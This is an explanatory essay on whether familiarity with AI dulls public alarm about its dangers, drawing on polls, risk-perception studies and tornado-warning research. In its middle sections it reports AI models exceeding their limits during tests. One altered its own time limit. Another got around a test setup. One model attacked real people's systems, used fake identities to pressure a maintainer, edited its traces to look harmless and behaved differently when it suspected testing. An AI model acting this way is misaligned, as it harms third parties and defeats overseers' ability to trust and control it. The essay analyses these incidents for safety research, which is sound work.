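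YouGov has a longer-running question, which it put to about a thousand Americans in each of 11 surveys between January 2021 and December 2025. In the wording given by Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), respondents choose whether most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans, will be able to in future, or never will. The word "robots" makes any trend hard to interpret, because someone who thinks a chatbot is cleverer than most people could still reasonably deny that most robots are. A better survey would ask the same people every year which tasks require intelligence, and separately which tasks AI can do. The AI effect would show up as respondents dropping tasks from the first list soon after adding them to the second.

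### People who changed their minds

Some people do change their views in response to AI's achievements. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

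Hofstadter also came to respect the machines, and began to fear them at the same time. By 2023 he was describing AI as an oncoming tsunami that would catch humanity off guard, and he said that the prospect terrified him and that he thought about it practically every day.

### Unintelligent and dangerous

Something can be dangerous without being intelligent. A virus has no intelligence but can kill millions of people. An AI agent that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can shut the hospital down whether or not anyone agrees that it was thinking. Pessimists argue that the public will get used to AI risks, but the AI effect supports their argument only if people fear intelligence itself, or if they start explaining away signs of danger as they do signs of intelligence.

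Many Americans don't seem to reason that way. In the May–June poll, far more people rated AI's reasoning below that of humans than above it, yet 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. Adults aged 45 and over rated its reasoning lower than younger adults did, and were also less likely to say the pace was about right (18% against 28%). Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports an October 2025 poll in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, as the title implies, then at least one American in ten must have held both views.

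A low opinion of AI's abilities could still leave people unprepared for particular dangers. People can worry about fake videos or lost jobs without thinking AI is clever. But someone who is sure that machines will never surpass us has little reason to ask for safeguards against AI outmanoeuvring the people trying to control it.

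## When danger signs stop counting as danger signs

In a September 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander listed intelligence tests that people abandoned once machines had passed them, and argued that people explain away signs of danger in AI in the same way. If he is right, people could read about AI misbehaving every week and never see any of the incidents as a warning.

### Alexander's argument

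Alexander writes that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to its users, act in ways its creators had not programmed and did not want, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done all of these things. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter in 2023 that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. An AI research program from Sakana, a Japanese startup, ran out of time on a task and changed its own time limit. OpenAI's model o1 worked around a faulty test set-up to reach a file that the testers had made inaccessible by mistake.

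Few people found any of this frightening, because each case had a dull explanation. Bing's declaration of love looked like buggy software. Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had examined the Sakana case in depth, pointed out that the program was meant to fix errors, and running out of time was an error. o1's testers had asked it to hack and had forgotten to tell it not to hack the test itself.

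The argument has four premises, although Alexander leaves the last one unstated.

1. People once named certain behaviours as proof that an AI was dangerous.
2. Real AI systems have since behaved in those ways.
3. Each case had a dull explanation, so hardly anyone found it alarming.
4. Future cases will have dull explanations too.

He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a time when everyone knows that AIs try to escape from their computers and manipulate their users, and people treat it as "just another problem for the cybersecurity people".

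Premise 4 is plausible for two reasons. First, everything a machine does has a cause in its training or surroundings, and the cause usually looks mundane once someone finds it. Second, if AI improves gradually, the first example of any dangerous behaviour will probably be clumsy.

But a dull explanation doesn't make a behaviour safe. Investigators may trace a plane crash to a loose bolt, and airlines still check their bolts afterwards. OpenAI's own comment on the o1 incident, which Alexander quotes, took both sides. The company called the behaviour benign and typical of ordinary troubleshooting, but added that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". (Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money or computing power.)

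Alexander concedes that each dismissal may be right. Nobody should have declared intelligence solved after the chatbot ELIZA talked to its first user, and nobody should live in fear of GPT-4 because it makes up journal references. But he worries that a long run of reasonable dismissals makes it hard to draw a red line anywhere.

### How small dismissals add up

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that today's AI systems tend towards unsafe behaviour. She then reads about an incident that is 1.2 times as likely if they do as if they don't. This very weak evidence should raise her estimate only to about 12%. But after ten independent incidents of the same kind, her estimate should be about 41%.

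A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each incident multiplies the odds by 1.2, so ten incidents multiply them by about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰). That gives odds of 6.2 to 9, or a probability of 6.2 ÷ 15.2 ≈ 41%. If she rounds each incident down to no evidence, she stays at 10% however many she reads about.

The 1.2 is invented. If a dull explanation is complete, meaning that a perfectly safe system would have done the same thing in the same situation, then the right figure is 1 and she loses nothing by ignoring the incident. Alexander's concession therefore matters, because he could be right that people are missing a pattern only if at least some of the dismissed incidents were slightly better evidence than people thought.

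A good objection to this calculation is that incidents often share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases, and each time a configuration mistake gave the model internet access although it had been told it had none. Together, these incidents provide much less evidence than four unrelated ones would.

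| How she counts ten incidents | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| As no evidence | 10% |
| As one piece of evidence, because they all share a cause | 12% |
| As three pieces of evidence, from three separate causes | 16% |
| As ten independent pieces of evidence | 41% |

Incidents with a shared cause should count as fewer warning signs only if that cause is something other than the tendency an observer is trying to detect. If ten agents misbehave because their training left them inclined to cheat on hard tasks, that inclination is the danger the observer is looking for, so all ten incidents still count.

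A reader should also consider the times nothing went wrong, which rarely make the news. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, but they are still some evidence that serious incidents are rare. A reader who only added up headlines would end up too worried, though dismissing them all might leave her too relaxed.

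### The UK test of July 2026

The cases in Alexander's essay were fairly harmless. A much more serious one occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and took action against real people and organisations.

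In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI listed mundane explanations for this behaviour also. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. No agent broke out of its test environment. Even so, AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and said this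 alone warranted attention.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but warned that they "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The woman with the 10% estimate would raise it to 78% if she treated the 19 actions as independent, but only to 12% if she treated them as one incident.

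The uneventful runs are evidence too. Suppose unsafe systems misbehave in 6% of runs and safe ones in 5%. A bad run is still 1.2 times as likely with an unsafe system, but each of the 112 uneventful runs is slightly more likely with a safe one. If the runs are independent, all 122 together should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 17%.

Instead of guessing at these numbers, researchers can remove the supposed cause of an incident and see whether the behaviour goes away. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought they weren't real. The researchers replayed the situation without a connection to the real internet and added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part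 in the test. As they did, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it kept attacking just as often.

The model's bad arguments about the maintainer also all led to the conclusion that the person was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced mistakes in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the idea of "motivated reasoning". They found a similar gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tried.

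A weakness of the replays is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. The researchers left one OpenAI model out of this part of the study for that reason. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replays, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing it.

### Was it shrugged off?

Alexander predicted that people would leave such incidents to cybersecurity specialists and think no more about them. The developers' reactions came close to this at first. OpenAI recalls in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood its model's break-in at Hugging Face "primarily as a security issue". Anthropic said on the day AISI published its report that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely,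 according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Both companies later took a more serious view. OpenAI now attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring its tests live. When another OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI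 Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026).

The people with the most information began with a dull explanation and moved away from it as they learned more, which is the opposite of what Alexander expected.

The press took the incidents seriously too, though they soon lost their novelty. On 22 July, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected such attacks "to become more commonplace", under a headline that included the word "unprecedented". Two weeks later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) introduced AISI's report with "It happened again". But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the run of disclosures had "rattled policymakers". The UK incident was still news in late October, when *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) covered the follow-up investigations.

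Some commentators who objected to the alarm still thought something was wrong. In *‘Going rogue’*, Kamal Ahmed (2026) argued that describing AI models as rogues or escaped prisoners suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the people responsible. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of Anthropic's case that the agents had done exactly what people told them to do.

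The British public seems to have seen it much as Ahmed did. In August 2026 YouGov asked who was most responsible when AI systems under test gain access to other organisations' computers. Most respondents (56%) named the company that built and deployed the system, and only 7% named the company whose computers it had entered. 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for the damage their AI causes and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, while 24% favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

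A person can therefore accept a dull explanation, such as a company's carelessness, and still demand safeguards. That weakens the link between Alexander's conclusion and the pessimist's, since people can want precautions because they blame someone as well as because they are afraid.

The poll doesn't show that the incidents made anyone more worried, because it has no earlier reading for comparison. People who hear about a break-in from a pollster may also call for regulation without having thought much about the subject before. Britons were already growing warier, and according to the Office for National Statistics, the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026, a month before the first of these disclosures.

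American focus groups provide a little more evidence. In July and August, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one case for safety rules worked with all of them. It started with present problems, such as job losses, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and finally to future catastrophe. So the break-in could still serve as a warning, at least as part of a longer argument, though the finding doesn't separate its effect from that of jobs or children's safety.

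People had laughed at Bing and forgotten Sakana, but this evidence suggests they did react when agents acted against real organisations. That counts against premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, that lowered alarm carries over to graver events. The evidence tests Alexander's claim about single incidents better than his claim about the long run. A better test of the long-run claim would compare this reaction with the reaction to the twentieth such break-in, especially if nobody is hurt in the first nineteen.

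### Writing the danger signs down in advance

If people reinterpret each danger sign after it appears, an obvious remedy is to agree beforehand on what will count as one. The signs that Alexander remembers from 2010 were too vague for this. "Hacking its way out of a test" could describe both o1 working around a broken set-up and an agent copying itself to a stranger's server, and it includes no plan for responding to either.

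A better definition of a danger sign would specify an observable event, who decides whether it has happened, and what must happen next. It would also settle which excuses are acceptable. For example, it could state whether misbehaviour still counts when testers have switched off the safety filters. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend a rule of this sort, under which evaluators would treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation.

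An American bill from July 2026 shows how hard it is to choose a good threshold. According to АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a Russian news summary, the bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a model after a loss of control. The triggers are at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic damage, or an attempt by the model to hide shutdown mechanisms.

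Thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million in damage are hard to reinterpret afterwards, but they are met only after a disaster has happened. Only the third condition is a warning sign in the ordinary sense. The UK incident would have met none of the three. Nobody died, AISI found no damage, and although the agent disguised its activity, AISI did not report that it hid a shutdown mechanism. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared this problem to a party whose guests agree to go home once things get out of hand, but are having too much fun to leave when someone starts a fire in the kitchen, and the house burns down.

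Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk and set the ratings at which the company would not release a model or develop it further. In April 2025 OpenAI removed one of the four, persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs, from the tracked risks. It put an AI's ability to copy itself and survive independently on a list of subjects for further research, without setting a threshold for it. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

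OpenAI changed the lines, but this was not a clear case of erasing one that a model had just crossed, because OpenAI had rated its models no higher than "medium" for persuasion and said other policies could deal with the risk. A sceptic might still worry about the clause on rivals, because it lets OpenAI treat another company's carelessness as a reason to relax. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare them and object.

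Keeping danger signs fixed can also lead to overreaction. If governments had acted on the signs from 2010, they might have shut down Bing's chatbot in 2023 over an embarrassing conversation. Some revision is sensible, as it was with tests of intelligence, provided that people revise the signs before the next incident.

### Who is doing the discounting?

The strongest objection to Alexander is that his evidence comes from specialists. He says the Sakana story made waves in his "corner of the Internet", and a person had to know how the program handled errors to dismiss it. Most people had never heard of the program, so they can't have become numb to that danger sign.

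Specialists discounted some of the 2026 incidents more than the public seems to have. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers considered the break-in "noisy, old-school, and stoppable". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said of the UK incident, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" (quoted by Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, treating it as a known type of fault.

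But they disagreed with one another, and those who gave a familiar explanation were not always indifferent. Mitchell thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems. He told Stokel-Walker that "we should take it extremely seriously", and pointed out that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers, all with strong financial reasons to prevent it. This also answers part of the common-cause reply, since one company's training methods can't explain incidents at its competitors.

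The objection answers the charge that the public has grown numb, but it doesn't remove the risk. Specialists design the tests, set the thresholds and decide which precautions to take, usually long before the public hears about a problem. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The public could not have corrected that mistake, however worried it was, because it didn't know about the open access until after the agents had used it.

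## Familiarity, dread and what an accident signals

Experts and the public often disagree about a danger because they mean different things by "risk". Experts' ratings of how risky something is closely follow the number of people it kills in an average year. Ordinary people can estimate those deaths fairly well, but their ratings also depend on other features, such as whether the danger could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

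Some of these features change as people get to know a technology, but others may not, so familiarity with AI could reduce some worries and leave others unchanged.

### A map of thirty hazards

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon connected with the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants scored each one from 1 to 7 on nine scales. These included how new the risk was, how well the people exposed to it understood it, whether those people could control it, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it at a gut level. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

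Averaging everyone's answers gives each of the 30 hazards nine ratings, and many of these ratings are correlated. In 2013, the hazards that seemed poorly understood by the people exposed to them also tended to seem poorly understood by science (a correlation of 0.85). The hazards that people dreaded at a gut level also tended to be rated likely to be fatal (0.75).

Researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying scores that could have produced all the columns. With two scores, each hazard's rating on a scale, measured from the average, is roughly:

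rating ≈ a × unknown risk + b × dread

The numbers a and b, called loadings, measure how closely the scale follows each score. In 2013, the scale for how well exposed people understood a risk had loadings of 0.98 on unknown risk and 0.03 on dread. For gut-level dread, the loadings were −0.20 and 0.90. The two scores accounted for 84% of the variation in the averaged ratings. (Dread as a factor is broader than the gut feeling, because it also includes ratings such as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal.)

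The table gives the 2013 averages for four hazards on four of the scales.

| Hazard | Not understood by those exposed | Dreaded at a gut level | Kills many at once | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Commercial flights | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear power | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Food colouring | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Slovic and colleagues mapped hazards by how unknown their risks were and how much people dreaded them. Cars and bicycles were low on both measures, while DNA technology and radioactive waste were high on both. Microwave ovens were high only on unknown risk, and commercial flying was high only on dread.

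Risk perceptions do not always divide neatly into two factors. In the original 1978 analysis, gut-level dread had a high loading on both factors (0.67 and 0.60). The cleaner split came from later studies, which Slovic summarised in 1987. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine scales to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. That could matter for AI, because someone might understand chatbots well and not expect a catastrophe, but still feel they have no say in how companies use them.

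### Nuclear power became familiar but stayed frightening

The map implies that AI will worry people less as it becomes familiar, because it will move down the scale of unknown risk. The history of nuclear power shows how this prediction can fail.

Between 1978 and 2013, the 30 hazards came to seem older and better understood. The average rating of how poorly people understood the risks they were exposed to fell from 3.8 to 3.0, but the average for gut-level dread hardly changed, going from 2.85 to 2.84. In 1978, nuclear power was extreme on both the unknown-risk and dread factors. By 2013 it ranked tenth on unknown risk but was still highest on dread. People seem to have become more familiar with nuclear power without finding it much less frightening.

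Dread can change, though. It fell considerably for commercial flying, and Fox-Glassman and Weber note that crashes and deaths had declined since the 1970s even though far more people were flying. Vaccinations rose on both factors although vaccines had become safer and more effective, perhaps because of loud public arguments against them. These cases suggest that a technology's safety record, and what people hear about it, matter more than how long it has been around. If so, years of using chatbots without harm might reduce dread of AI, but a run of break-ins by AI agents would work against that.

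The comparison over time is rough. Both groups were small, and online workers from across the United States may have differed from Oregon's civic volunteers for reasons unrelated to the 35 years between them.

The 2013 results also cast doubt on the idea that people fear unknown risks. Among hazards that people dreaded equally, they rated the ones they understood better as riskier. This makes sense for handguns and cigarettes, which people know are deadly, because becoming more familiar with a danger can mean learning how bad it is.

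Overall, people had become more accepting of hazards. The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer fell from half in 1978 to 26% in 2013. People may have lowered their standard for an acceptable risk. But many of the hazards had also become less deadly, and the share of Americans who smoked had fallen from 34% to 19%. We can't tell these explanations apart using a survey that records only whether people accept a risk.

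### Small accidents that cause great alarm

The other prediction from the map is that a minor accident can cause great alarm if people don't understand the technology. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It killed nobody at the time, and they expected few later cancers, if any. But it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors worldwide.

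A formula based on the number of deaths would have predicted very little reaction to the accident. Slovic and colleagues think it alarmed people because it suggested that nobody understood reactors well enough to control them, so worse accidents might follow. In other words, it had a high signal value, which is how much people infer from an accident about the chance of further and worse ones.

In a test of this idea, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Some were familiar misfortunes, such as a bus skidding on ice, which reveals little about the safety of other buses. Others suggested a wider problem, such as a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. But how worried they would be, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another accident, depended on how strongly the accident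 suggested a wider problem, and the number of deaths made no difference.

In a second study, 78 students rated how strong a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be for each of 30 hazards. These ratings of signal value correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined, as expected if the two factors are independent (√(0.58² + 0.71²) ≈ 0.92).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how familiarity should affect reactions to AI accidents. If everything is measured in standard deviations from the average hazard, then:

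signal value ≈ 0.71 × unknown risk + 0.58 × dread

Suppose AI starts two standard deviations above average on both unfamiliarity and dread. An AI accident then has a signal value of about 2.6 (1.42 from unfamiliarity and 1.16 from dread). If AI becomes as familiar as the average technology but people dread it as much as before, the signal value falls by more than half, to about 1.2.

This is one of the pessimist's better arguments. It supports premise 3, that lowered alarm carries over to graver events, without assuming that anyone has become numb. But the formula comes from comparing different hazards at one time, and nobody has shown that it describes a single technology as it becomes familiar. AI may also keep returning to the unknown end of the scale, because someone who has used a chatbot for three years may know almost nothing about agents that act on their own.

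What people think caused an accident should matter too. If they blame a break-in on one badly configured test, it is like the bus on ice, but if they blame it on how developers train models, it is more like the faulty steering.

The break-ins of summer 2026 caused little harm, but they should have had a high signal value because they revealed something new about AI agents. Yet Quinnipiac University found little change in American opinion afterwards. People may have seen the incidents as a warning for companies and governments but not for themselves, or few people may have followed the story closely. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that technical assessments alone can't explain such reactions, and that researchers also need to consider social and cultural influences.

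### Where AI belongs on the map

Researchers often assume that AI is new and hard to control. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes it that way but doesn't measure either quality. The study used nine questions about AI's risks to sort 5,255 Americans from a Pew survey into four groups. The largest was "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%), and another 29% were in "Extreme Alarm".

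The groups that were more concerned about AI also thought that familiar dangers, such as speeding and distracted driving, were worse in their own communities. So some concern about AI probably reflects how much a person worries in general, and using a chatbot is unlikely to change that.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. It found that 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Most people therefore understand this fault, but 70% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. People disagreed about control, with 42% agreeing that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) can only do what humans tell it to do, and 33% disagreeing.

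Different AI risks probably belong in different places on the map. Chatbot errors seem to belong near bicycles and power mowers, as familiar problems that people can guard against. An agent that attacks other people's computers is closer to where people placed DNA technology in the 1980s. A survey that asks only about "AI" averages the two, so people could become calmer about chatbot errors and more afraid of such agents while the result stayed the same.

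Research on public attitudes to AI has largely neglected the most extreme possibilities. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011 and found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from their surveys and experiments. These studies are therefore much better evidence about attitudes to things like medical software than about fear of losing control of AI.

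Even if people learn that a disaster is unlikely, they may not find it less risky. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a survey of a representative German sample in which people's estimates of how likely an AI scenario was had little or nothing to do with how risky they considered it. People mainly learn from years without a disaster that one is unlikely. If Americans judge risk the same way, that may do little to reduce their dread.

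### Are people who use AI less afraid?

Earlier studies mostly found that people who know AI better like it more. A 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and colleagues found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and AI surgery, but not autonomous weapons. This is consistent with treating dread as separate from familiarity, because a weapon that chooses its own targets is frightening however well people understand it.

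Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, summarise this work along with German research by Said and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. Palm and colleagues predicted that people with more experience of ChatGPT would be less concerned. They surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and list experience with such tools among the main factors associated with concern, together with gender, trust in science and caution about innovation. But a survey taken once can't show whether using AI shaped people's attitudes or their attitudes led them to use it.

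Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed the answers of about 5,100 workers to Pew's December 2022 survey. Of these, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford asked whether using AI narrows this gap by making the threat feel real, widens it by reassuring people that AI can't do their job, or has no effect.

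Among light users, those who expected a major impact on workers in general were about 40 percentage points more likely to expect one on themselves than those who didn't. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. Heavy users were no more likely than light users to expect a major impact on workers in general, so they differed mainly in how often they applied that expectation to themselves. The difference remained when Ford adjusted for workers' industry, age, income and education.

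Ford treats this as evidence that familiarity makes concern more personal, but a "major impact" could be a good one. A programmer who expected AI to double her output would count as concerned. The survey also took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when 35% of the workers already counted as heavy users of AI. Most of these heavy users must have been thinking of older technology, such as voice assistants and film recommendations. The study is evidence that using AI doesn't always reassure people, not that chatbots frighten them.

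### Why wider use hasn't calmed the country

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew reworded the question between those surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But Pew kept the same wording for its question about ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025, and the share who had used it rose from 18% to 34%. Over those two years, Pew's measure of concern stayed at about 50%, and several other pollsters have since found growing worry.

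This is compatible with the studies in which people familiar with AI are less worried, provided that people who like AI are more likely to start using it. In the invented example below, 16 people out of 100 start using chatbots and nobody changes their mind about AI. The 16 were already somewhat less worried than those who remain non-users.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
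|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33 | 13 (39%) | 67 | 37 (55%) | 50 |
| 2026 | 49 | 20 (41%) | 51 | 30 (59%) | 50 |

Users are less worried than non-users in both years, although using chatbots has calmed nobody. Worry even rises within each group, because the 16 people who became users were more worried than the existing users but less worried than the remaining non-users.

Using chatbots could also have a real calming effect that doesn't show in the national trend. Suppose chatbot use caused the whole 16-point difference in concern between users and non-users in 2024. If another 16% of the population started using chatbots, national concern would fall by only about 2.6 points (0.16 × 16). That is about the margin of error for a change between two Pew surveys, and a small increase in worry about jobs would hide it.

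People familiar with the subject can also end up less worried than others simply because the others became more alarmed. After the Harvard talk on AI and extinction, Kestin and Soares found a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimated risk, which was absent until newcomers raised their estimates. A researcher who surveyed the audience only afterwards might have concluded that familiarity reduces concern.

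### Worry about society and worry about oneself

Many people are comfortable using AI themselves but worry about what it will do to everyone else. Eom and colleagues asked respondents how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, the average American and themselves. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two answers out of five.

| AI's effect on | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
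| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| You personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

The usual explanation for such a gap, that people think bad things happen to others, may explain the 10.6-point difference between the average American and oneself. It can't explain the larger difference, 13.9 points, between society and the average American. Some dangers, such as a loss of trust in news or elections, may seem to threaten society more than the typical person. The benefit ratings show almost no gap, so people don't simply think that AI will affect others more than themselves.

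People who use AI see what it does for them, and many find it helpful. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said that using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said it hurt. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, the 30% amounts to about six in ten users (30 ÷ 49 ≈ 61%). But 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16% who expected a positive one. An office worker who saves an hour a day with a chatbot has learned very little about whether AI will cause mass unemployment or help a criminal attack a power station.

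Some worries could even grow with familiarity. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks for society as high. When asked why, people who rated AI negatively most often said that it erodes human abilities and connections. People may notice this slow harm only after AI becomes common. A teacher, for instance, may start worrying about it after students have handed in many essays written by AI.

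Familiarity seems most likely to reduce the fears that come from not knowing what a tool does. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 40% rated generative AI as highly risky for society, compared with 49% for AI in general. Familiarity may explain this gap, because generative AI is the kind that many people have tried. But before the question about AI in general, respondents read a description that mentioned the military and machines replacing humans, and the two questions may also have used different answer labels. Ratings of personal risk were almost the same for both (23% and 24%).

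Greater use has not removed concern about jobs, privacy or the speed of progress. In February 2026, for example, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Judging by nuclear power, fear of an AI catastrophe could also last for decades after the technology becomes familiar. It is less clear whether people will still treat a small accident as a warning. Researchers could test this by describing the same minor AI accident to a new sample every year and asking how likely it makes a worse one seem. If later samples saw less danger in the accident, people would be less likely to recognise the early signs of a catastrophe, even if they still dreaded one.

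## False alarms, near misses and warning fatigue

Most people will never see an AI agent break into a server. They hear about the danger from someone else, so their reaction depends partly on whether they trust the person warning them.

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that the farmers ignore him when a real one comes. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz borrowed the story for *Cry Wolf*, his 1984 book about false alarms, and researchers now use "cry-wolf effect" for a loss of trust in warnings after earlier ones came to nothing. This differs from habituation because the farmers are as afraid of wolves as ever but no longer trust the boy.

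Habituation and distrust bear differently on premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, that lowered alarm carries over to graver events. Habituation spreads mainly to similar events, but distrust of a source can extend to anything that source says next, however grave. That distrust may not extend to other sources, though. Someone who no longer believes the head of an AI company may still believe a government testing institute.

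"Warning fatigue" is a looser term for any decline in people's response after many warnings, and it doesn't always involve distrust. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of the idea, points out that people who stop evacuating after several false alarms may just be tired, because carrying out a survival plan is exhausting. A family that has twice driven inland for nothing may stay home the third time even though they believe the forecast.

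### Do false alarms cost lives?

Much of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings. Each warning covers a particular area for a set time, so forecasters can check afterwards whether it was right. About three in four are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, after accounting for other influences such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came.

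However, they had no data on how people responded to the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done, within a month of a tornado warning in their area. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But they were no more likely to think that false alarms were common. This is awkward for the theory, which holds that people ignore warnings after noticing how often they are wrong. People in those counties may have had a vague sense of it that the survey didn't pick up, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

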